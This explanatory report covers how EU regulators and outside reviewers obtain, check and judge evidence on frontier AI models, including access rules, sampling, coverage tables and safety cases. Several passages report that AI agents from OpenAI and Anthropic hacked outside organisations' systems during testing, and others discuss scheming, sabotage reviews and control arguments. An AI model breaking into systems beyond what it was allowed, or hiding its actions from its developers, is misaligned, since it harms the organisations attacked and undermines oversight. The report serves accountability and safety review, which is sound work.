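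I think closer review is the stronger position, at least in the form the Court of Justice gave it. The committee could have met the Court's demand with a paragraph on clumping, which would have taken little effort if it had an answer. If it had none, the label rested on a calculation nobody had properly checked. The complaint about super-experts is much stronger against judges who pick the density themselves, because they would be replacing a committee's mistake with their own amateur guess.

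Unequal access to these tests remains troubling. Review doesn't always favour deregulation, since the insurers in *State Farm* wanted to keep a safety rule and the campaigners in the arms case wanted fewer weapons sales. But EU law makes it hard for anyone not directly affected by a measure to sue over it, which in practice favours companies. In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch calls the ruling a victory for industrial lobbies and a setback for public health. It also alleges that the industry refused to give the authorities adequate information on the very small forms of the substance. If so, the companies benefited from uncertainty they had helped to create. A court could guard against this by asking who held the missing information, usually the developer in the case of a frontier AI model, before blaming the regulator for the gap.

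## How a reviewer obtains the evidence on a frontier model

The developer of a frontier model runs most of the tests on it, keeps the logs and controls the computers it runs on. A regulator can study only what the developer volunteers or what the law lets the regulator demand. A court that later reviews the regulator's decision works mainly from the regulator's file, so the judges probably won't see a test result that the regulator never received.

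The EU's AI Act sets out how evidence gets from the company to the regulator and, if they end up in dispute, to a court. Many of the details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### The Model Report

The AI Office should receive some of the evidence without having to ask for it. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Code's chapter on safety and security (2025) commits signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the EU market. A company can get up to 15 extra business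 days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith.

A Model Report has to explain:

- what the model is, how the developer trained it and how people are expected to use it
- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, how much safety margin it left and what would make this reasoning fail
- how it identified and analysed the risks, which evaluations it ran and what safeguards it added
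- what outside evaluators reported, or why the developer didn't use any

The developer must update the report if something undermines its reasons for release, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets a summary at most.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must also include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. These let the AI Office check the developer's interpretation of a test, but five samples can miss a lot. Suppose that in 3 of its 30 attempts on the simulated network, Model M took over an administrator's account and then ran out of time. The chance that five attempts picked at random include none of those three is

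27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26 ≈ 0.57

So someone reading the samples would, more often than not, see only hopeless failures. With 20 samples, the chance of missing all three would fall to about 3%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the Code commits developers to supply any runs that materially affect how people understand a risk. But the developer decides which runs those are, and the AI Office has to suspect a problem before it asks for more.

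### Alerts and requests for information

The AI Office can ask questions on its own initiative or when outside scientists prompt it. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, most of them academics, to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons.

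Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the votes of a majority of the panel, which is 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

The panel must go through the AI Office to get documents from a company. The member in charge of a task can ask the Office to request them if at least a third of the panel backs the request, but the Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only that member and up to two contributors may read what the company sends. If the panel wanted to base an alert on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to rely on what three colleagues felt able to tell them.

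Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists failure to answer as a separate ground for a fine.

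These letters also help anyone who later reviews the regulator, who can compare the questions with the answers to find points the developer avoided and topics the regulator never raised.

### Testing the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the board that represents the member states. The office may do this to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel. Before it asks for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the company's internal tests and safeguards.

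The decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline. The European Commission's implementing regulation lists several kinds of access, which allow very different tests:

| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses | Set tasks and score the answers, usually with the developer's safeguards switched on |
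| Internal access | Test versions and tools that customers don't get |
| Source code | Check how the surrounding software helps or limits the model |
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Train the model further to find out the most it can do |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and with what safeguards |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Examine what happens inside the system while it works on a task |

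The Commission may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A provider that offered an API but blocked every question about hacking would presumably break this rule if the evaluators were there to test hacking.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and it may need them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed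 the expert before, presumably because an expert who hopes for more work from the Commission may not be fully independent of it.

Experts declare their interests, and the provider may object to an expert in writing. But the Commission can end an appointment over an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, which is hard for a company that may know little about the expert's finances.

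### From preliminary findings to the courts

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings that may end in a fine. These proceedings give the developer its best opportunity to see and contest the evidence:

1. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings.
2. The provider can then ask for access to the Commission's file.
3. It gets at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence.
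4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.
5. The provider can challenge a fine before the General Court, normally within two months.

The developer can read every document that the preliminary findings mention, except for other people's business secrets. The Commission shows the rest of the file, unredacted, to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer, but not to the developer's own engineers. The outside experts may not tell the developer what they have read, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

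This protects rivals and other informants, but it also makes errors harder to find. Like the university in the microscope case, a developer's engineers are well placed to notice a mistake, such as an evaluator using the wrong settings. They can catch it if the preliminary findings mention the test report, but probably not if the report is elsewhere in the file.

The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. If one of the AI Office's evaluators wrote a memo doubting the result, the developer would have no right to see it. EU judges can order an institution to produce documents, but someone must first give them a reason to do so.

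A developer has fewer written guarantees when the Commission wants its model withdrawn than when it faces a fine. The rules on preliminary findings and access to the file apply to fines. For restriction, withdrawal and recall, the Act refers to Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks, as Mishcon de Reya's text of Article 94 shows. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, give the company at least 10 working days to comment first. Article 18 doesn't provide for access to the file. A developer could still demand access under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives every person access to their own file, but it would have to argue for what a company facing a fine gets under detailed rules. This seems backwards, since losing the European market could cost a developer far more than a fine.

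If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The file behind such an order could contain very little evidence.

A case can also end without anyone testing the evidence. Under Article 93, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Neither side then has much reason to go to court. But the Commission can reopen a closed fine case that relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a developer that hid a test result could still have its case reopened.

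### Secrets, security and the developer's objections

The Commission consulted on a draft of the implementing regulation before adopting the final version. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft already covered evaluations, the selection of experts and the safeguards in fine proceedings. Developers would understandably object to such rules, and the final text addresses some of the likely objections better than others.

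The weights are a developer's most valuable asset, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Each outside evaluator who has access to the weights adds a way for them to leak. The final text requires the Commission to assess an expert's security before appointing them, and the expert must maintain appropriate protections throughout. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't set a minimum level of security, so a developer has to trust the Commission's assessment.

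The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might prepare the model for them. But companies use logs to detect theft, and a later reviewer needs some record of what the evaluators did. With those logs off, the Commission's own notes may be the only record, and the regulation doesn't specify whether the developer can see them or whether they count as internal documents. The Commission could avoid most disputes over this by keeping complete logs and citing them in its preliminary findings, which would entitle the developer to a copy.

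A company can't keep a document out of the file just by marking it confidential. The Commission may ask it to justify the claim for each document and to supply a redacted version with a short description of each passage removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Even without the removed text, a reviewer can use the descriptions to see, for example, that page 12 contained test results, and ask whether the regulator read them.

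### The first enforcement steps

The incidents that led to the first investigation became public just before the Commission's powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies had told the Commission before they told the public.

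Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 29 August, five days later than Mätzler does, and describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine if it gives a false answer. Article 91, however, obliges a provider of a general-purpose model to supply the information.

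OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission convened the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, but ECO reports that Virkkunen spoke of specific questions sent on 6 November.

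In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By the spokesperson's account, the Commission had not yet used its power to test either company's models.

The AI Office may also have to defend its right to request evidence. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and these incidents happened during testing. A Commission official told journalists that it won't apply the rules to the testing phase, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court sided with the lawyers, the AI Office could struggle to compel evidence about tests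 on unreleased models, and would then depend on what companies volunteer about some of the most worrying incidents so far.

### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

In the EU procedure, the Commission selects the outside evaluators and pays panel members for tasks the AI Office assigns them. In the United States, Illinois's bill SB 315 contains an audit duty, California has chosen a registry of auditors, and some developers have made their own promises.

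An audit duty means that a developer can't simply turn reviewers away, but the value of that duty depends on who hires the reviewers. Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An AI auditor hired the same way would have the same reason. Outsiders can use a registry to see who the auditors are, and a state could use one to exclude those who do poor work, but a registry doesn't by itself give an auditor access to a model or a company's files.

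In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might hear about a failed test that nobody wrote up, which a request for documents would miss. But a voluntary promise gives the evaluator no legal right to stay, and the company could restrict access if the findings became inconvenient.

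A reviewer's right to publish matters as much as the right to examine the evidence. METR had both for its Frontier Risk Report. An expert appointed by the Commission might see much more of a model but must keep confidential information secret.

| Reviewer | Who appoints them | What they may see | What they may make public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent expert evaluating a model for the EU | The Commission | Whatever access the Commission obtains, possibly including weights | Nothing confidential |
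| Member in charge of a task for the EU's scientific panel | The Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair | Company documents that the AI Office agrees to request | The panel's opinions, without business secrets |
| Developer's outside lawyers and experts in a fine case | The developer | Most of the Commission's file | Nothing, except to others bound by the same terms |
| METR, for its Frontier Risk Report | No regulator; the companies cooperated | Non-public information from four developers | Its findings, without needing the companies' approval |

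The two kinds of review could check each other. A court or a journalist can compare an independent group's public report with the regulator's decision, and a regulator can demand the documents that the group never got.

### What thin access hides

If Model M's file contained only the score, a reviewer could object that the regulator had asked for nothing else but could say little about what the score meant. With the full logs, the reviewer might find that the model had refused to attack anything in 22 of the 30 attempts. Only the other 8 would then have tested its skill, and the reviewer could fault the regulator for treating all 30 as evidence of inability. The logs wouldn't show what the model would have done in the 22 attempts if it had cooperated. To find out, the regulator would have needed a version of the model that didn't refuse, or the weights to make one, and a procedural reviewer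 who doesn't run tests couldn't supply the missing results later.

The reviewer can, however, examine how the gap arose. Because the Commission has to specify the access it wants, its decision will show whether it asked for the model's weights or only for API access. If it asked only for API access, the file should include a reason, such as the risk of theft or the limited purpose of the test. If the developer offered less than the Commission asked for, the file should record that too, so that the reviewer doesn't blame the Commission for evidence the developer withheld.

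Even the company may not have some of the evidence. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing. The AI Office could read every file such a company has and still find no record of an intrusion by its agents. It would have to look elsewhere, for instance in the logs of the organisations the agents had attacked.

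## Checking that the evidence is comprehensive

A reviewer with full access to a developer's files still doesn't know what the files ought to contain. The report on Model M's 30 failed attacks could be accurate in every line and leave out the test that mattered most. Evidence is comprehensive if it covers everything relevant to the judgement, including whatever speaks against the conclusion. A reviewer can check this in six steps:

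1. Write down every question that the risk judgement depends on.
2. Match each question to the evidence on file.
3. Compare the model that the developer tested with the model that it will release.
4. Look for contrary results, abandoned tests, outside findings and dissent.
5. Reproduce a sample of the results.
6. Ask why the evidence-gathering stopped when it did.

### Writing the questions first

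The reviewer should list the topics the evidence needs to cover before opening the developer's file. Otherwise the reviewer tends to use the developer's table of contents as the list, and won't notice which topics the developer skipped.

A simple method is to work backwards from a harm. A criminal could use Model M to shut down a hospital's computers only if he had access to the model, the model was capable of the attack, and both its safeguards and the hospital's defences failed. The reviewer can then ask whether the evidence covers each of these conditions. For a starting set of harms, the reviewer can use the four kinds of risk that the EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

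Each question has to be narrow enough for a test to answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting developers' tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, a developer has to state what kind of attacker it is worried about, how the attacker would cause harm and what help the attacker would need from the model. One example is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. A developer can test whether the model gives expert advice on the laboratory techniques that such a group could not manage without help, whereas "Is the model dangerous in biology?" is too vague to test.

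### The coverage table

Suppose that Model M's file consists of a test report, a launch plan and a short description of the safeguards. The reviewer could match the questions to the evidence like this:

| Question | Evidence on file | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can Model M break into an organisation's network on its own? | 30 failed attempts on one simulated network | Tests on other kinds of network |
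| Can it help a person break in? | None | Any test with human users |
| Can it help someone make a biological or chemical weapon? | None | A test, or a reason for not running one |
| Who will be able to use it? | Launch plan: anyone with a paid account | Nothing |
| Will its safeguards hold? | Description of a filter that blocks hacking requests | Any attempt to get past the filter |
| Did the developer test the version that it will release? | Test report names a version from six weeks before launch | A comparison of the two versions |
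| Will customers have the same tools and time as the testers? | Tests allowed one hour and no web access; customers will get web access and longer runs | A test under launch conditions |

The regulator approved Model M based on the evidence in the first row. The other rows don't prove that this was wrong. For instance, the regulator might not have needed a test on biological weapons if the developer had removed all biology from the training data. When a cell is empty, the reviewer can ask the regulator why, and the finding depends on whether the file contains an answer.

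Filled cells can also mislead. The description of the filter is evidence that a filter exists, but the row is about whether the filter will keep working. A reviewer who only checked that a document was there would count this row as covered.

### The tested model and the released model

Developers often test an early version of a model because training and adjustment continue until shortly before launch. STREAM requires them to state whether the tested version was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. If they did not test the released version, they should also estimate how much its capabilities differ from those of the versions they tested.

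A regulator needs test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing with safeguards on may understate what a criminal could do after disabling them. Testing with them off doesn't always reveal the model's maximum capability either, because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also damage its skills. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 model scored higher with safeguards than without in two of the company's chemical and biological tests.

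The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported no progress from o1 to its successor o3, since both scored 59%. OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions with a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation that built the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which requires them to find every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI's report came out before SecureBio published its recommendation, so OpenAI need not have hidden anything, but anyone relying on the 59% would have missed the improvement.

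A model's test score depends partly on the tools and computing budget it is given. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model's average score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when testers add supporting software, raise the limits on time and text, and count the best of five answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers would tick the tools a model can use, such as web browsing or running code, and list known gaps in their tests. Users of such models can add tools the developer never considered, so the reviewer has to compare the test with what people could plausibly build, as well as with the product at launch.

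### Results that never reached the file

A developer can mislead a regulator without falsifying anything, by reporting only its favorable results. Suppose each attack a model attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding. A batch of ten attempts then has a 35% chance of containing no successes, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If the developer runs three batches, there is a 72% chance that at least one has no successes. If it submits only that batch, the model will appear harmless.

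McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They also note that AI companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Those benchmarks measured general ability, and they warn only that similar selection might occur in future safety tests, where a developer wants a low score rather than a high one.

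A reviewer can look for signs of selection by comparing documents. If the developer's test plan lists six tests and its report covers five, the developer should explain what happened to the sixth. Records of computing time may show runs that appear in no report. A test that appears in the reports for the developer's last three models but not in the current one may have produced an unwelcome result. Under STREAM, developers must report results under alternative conditions, such as with different tools, or state that they didn't test any, and a false statement is riskier for a company than silence.

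The reviewer should also ask who else has examined the model. Some outside evaluators work under an exit clause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that this clause lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. If an evaluator tested a model and published nothing, the reviewer can't assume the findings were good. Even published findings may be incomplete. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

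Reviewers often find more evidence by asking questions than by reading alone. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR followed up on the arguments in Anthropic's drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence, some in writing and some in conversation. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the unredacted text, answered more than two dozen questions, and shared a draft of a review by its own internal critics. An internal review of this kind is one of the best places to look for dissent, because internal critics know what the company tried and what it dropped.

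Outside reviewers are useful partly because people who have built an argument tend to notice the evidence that supports it. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes important gaps that an external review found in Google DeepMind's argument that its model was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). The review attributed the gaps to the state of the field and did not single out the company.

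### Reproducing a sample

A reviewer can reproduce results at three levels of effort. Recounting means adding up the scores again from the logs. Rescoring means having a competent person mark the transcripts again without seeing the original marks. Rerunning means giving the model the same tasks again, which requires access to the model. A procedural reviewer can recount and rescore from the file, perhaps with an expert's help, and check whether the regulator or an outside evaluator reran any tests.

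Recounting survey responses can reveal mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, no longer raised any issue with how the company presented the evidence. METR's bigger objection, which a recount could not fix, was that the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

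With only 30 attempts, a reviewer of Model M could rescore all of them. With thousands of results, the reviewer would have to rescore a random sample instead. If a share *p* of the marks is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one wrong mark is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of the marks are wrong, a sample of 20 would include a wrong mark 64% of the time, and a sample of 59 would include one 95% of the time. The reviewer has to draw the sample, since a developer could choose marks that it knows to be right. It also makes sense to add any borderline results on which the decision depends.

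Full transcripts are the hardest material to get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of disclosure, from yes-or-no statements about a company's internal results, through details of its methods, to full transcripts. Transcripts help an evaluator detect incorrect methods or misleading results, but they might also contain instructions for causing harm. A company can redact those passages, but if the redactions cover the answers, nobody can rescore them, and the reviewer should record those results as unchecked.

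### Why the testing stopped

Testers can always run another test, so they need a reason to stop. They may have answered the question, spent the budget or reached the launch date, but they may also have stopped because they liked the result. Reviewers can ask whether the testers would have stopped at the same point if the result had been the opposite. If Model M had broken into the network on its thirtieth attempt, the developer would probably have looked for a fault in the test and tried again. A developer that investigates alarming results but accepts reassuring ones will collect evidence that is biased towards finding the model safe.

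Plans written in advance make omissions easier to detect. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this beforehand. They also want developers to report how long the safety team had to consider the results before launch, because some teams have had only days or hours.

The file also has a cut-off date for new evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, a gap that now seems long to him. He adds that a trust with the authority to request an outside review of the report had not done so. A reviewer of a regulator's decision would check whether anything important happened between the cut-off date and the decision.

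### What developers leave out of their reports

Regulators' files on frontier models are mostly confidential, so researchers have studied the reports that developers publish, often called model cards or system cards. These reports give some idea of which rows in a coverage table are likely to be empty.

The most detailed comparison is by Reed and colleagues, who checked the chemical and biological sections of three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The standard has 28 criteria, at most 23 of which apply to any one test because some are alternatives. At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partly, and no report met the other seven. Coverage of any single test was much thinner:

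| Developer's report | Criteria met at least partly |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o3, two of its tests | 11 of 20 and 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

None of the three gave an example question, fully described its elicitation (the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can), or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison. The original report showed readers that the model had improved, but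 not that it had reached expert level.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports at the time were probably worse. They also thought reporting was improving, and three reports from 2025 can't show what developers leave out today.

Broader surveys are less precise but have similar findings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies disclose about dangerous capabilities. In one case, a company mentioned tests designed by experts but gave no details or numerical results.

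*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers bias, privacy, environmental costs and other social effects, but not dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published at release, and 248 later sources, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the sampling, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on any topic it omitted. Sampling less easily explains the trend within companies. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests thoroughly for some early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

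In ten interviews, Reuel and colleagues also asked people at AI developers why such gaps arise. One said that companies leave out environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they help the business or "if regulation forces us". The first answer suggests that a company may be withholding figures it has, and the second that it may never have run the evaluation. A reader of the public report can't tell which happened, but a regulator with the power to demand documents can find out.

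A complete report can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion with badly flawed evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own completeness scores and adds that some important information exists only in records of how people ran a test. A good STREAM score would save the reviewer time in filling in the coverage table, but it wouldn't show that the evidence in the table was sound.

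### Glyphosate and the rules on what counts

Reviewers also have to know what the decision-maker was willing to count as evidence. In 2015 two expert bodies disagreed about whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, causes cancer. In March the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

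IARC and EFSA had different rules on evidence when they assessed glyphosate. IARC uses only publicly available studies, so that outsiders can check its work. EFSA also counted unpublished studies that manufacturers had to submit to get the chemical approved. IARC considered studies of the products that farmers spray, which contain other ingredients, whereas EFSA's conclusion concerned glyphosate alone. EFSA suggested that the other ingredients might explain some of the signs of DNA damage.

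These rules don't account for the whole disagreement, because the two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. But the choice of studies can matter a great deal. In 2019 the researcher Charles Benbrook compared IARC's evidence on DNA damage with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which, like EFSA, considered company studies. He found that 99% of the unpublished company studies were negative, while about 70% of the published studies that IARC used were positive. Benbrook isn't a neutral observer, because he has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

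A regulator can defend a rule that counts only published studies or one that also counts companies' unpublished studies. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so a body that reads only published work may see too many of them. Companies have an interest in negative results, and outsiders couldn't check the unpublished studies. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release some of them. A reviewer should therefore write the rule at the top of the coverage table, find out whether the regulator chose it before seeing the results, and ask whether the conclusion would hold under a different rule.

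An AI regulator has to make similar choices. It could count only published tests, which outsiders can examine, or include a developer's confidential ones. It also has to choose between testing the model alone and testing the product with web access and other tools, much as the two agencies chose between pure glyphosate and the weedkiller that people buy.

### How complete is complete enough?

Regulators can fairly object that no record is complete. Model M could attack thousands of kinds of network in hundreds of configurations, so a reviewer looking for a gap in the evidence could always find one. If any gap were enough to invalidate a decision, developers could overturn any restriction and campaign groups could overturn any approval.

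Reviewers should ask only for evidence that is relevant to the decision. Missing evidence is relevant if a plausible result would have led a reasonable regulator to decide differently. For example, nobody has tested Model M on a network whose computers all have Portuguese names, but that test is unnecessary because no plausible result would change the decision. A test with web access would be relevant, because an attacker could use the web to look up known weaknesses, and a model that fails without it might succeed with it. The clumping of titanium dioxide particles was also relevant because it could have changed the calculation on which the classification depended.

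Which evidence is relevant also depends on what the regulator is deciding. If Model M were being released only to 20 vetted security firms, the reviewer could worry less about whether it helps amateurs. The same file might be comprehensive enough for a limited release but not for a public one.

A weakness of this test is that calling an answer plausible means predicting the result of an experiment nobody has run, and a regulator that wants to approve a model will find most gaps irrelevant. The reviewer can limit this problem by looking for a reason the regulator wrote down at the time, and by asking whether competent people in the field would have considered the question open.

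### Threats that nobody listed

The coverage table can help a reviewer find questions that lack answers, but not questions that nobody thought to ask. Suppose Model M is poor at hacking into networks but very good at persuading employees to give up their passwords. If none of the developer, the regulator and the reviewer has thought of persuasion, the table will have no row for it. They could then fill every cell and still miss the most likely route to a break-in.

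This has probably happened already. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A table that listed only the ways customers might misuse a released model would have omitted harm caused by testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It also warns that the areas where it lists few problems may just be poorly understood.

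A regulator can reduce the danger of missing threats by asking two teams to list them separately, then using the overlap between the lists to estimate how many both teams missed. Software engineers use a similar method, borrowed from biologists who count wild animals, to estimate how many bugs their inspectors have missed. If one team lists 12 threats, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is probably missing.

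The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is about equally easy to think of. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the formula will underestimate the number of missing threats. If both teams draw all their threats from the same published list, their lists will match completely and the estimate will be zero.

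## Checking that the conclusion follows from the evidence

A reviewer who has found no serious gap in a regulator's file still has to check the step from the evidence to the decision. The file may barely mention that step. A summary of Model M's tests could report the 30 failures in one sentence and call the model safe in the next, and the reviewer would have to work out what the writer had assumed in between.

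### How a safety case sets out an argument

Companies in nuclear power, aviation and the railways write safety cases to bring such assumptions into the open. They break the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims, and break those down further, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, adapted this method to AI models and cyberattacks. Their template has five main parts:

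- A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model can't help a beginner find security flaws".
- Evidence supports the most specific claims. It can be a test result, an expert's opinion or a record of how the developer ran a test.
- An argument connects a claim to the smaller claims or evidence beneath it. It may split a claim into parts, or replace a claim about real attacks with one about a similar exercise.
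- A side-claim states what an argument takes for granted, for instance that the list of parts is complete or that the exercise resembles a real attack.
- A defeater is a specific reason for doubting a claim, an item of evidence or a step in the argument.

The template starts from the ways someone might do harm. In its main example, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer can't test this on a real power station, so it gives the model capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver finds a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The developer also estimates how non-experts and apprentice security specialists would score without the model. The model's help is worrying if it raises a non-expert to the apprentices' level.

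Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning holds if the same tasks are difficult for models and people. But a model could fail an exercise designed for apprentices and still be good at something that few experts can do.

In this kind of safety case, called an inability argument, the developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, even with all its safeguards off. A developer can also argue that its safeguards would stop the model from doing harm (control), or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches an inability argument, dividing the claim into several capabilities that the model must not have. It warns that such a case might not be sufficient,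 even for near-future models.

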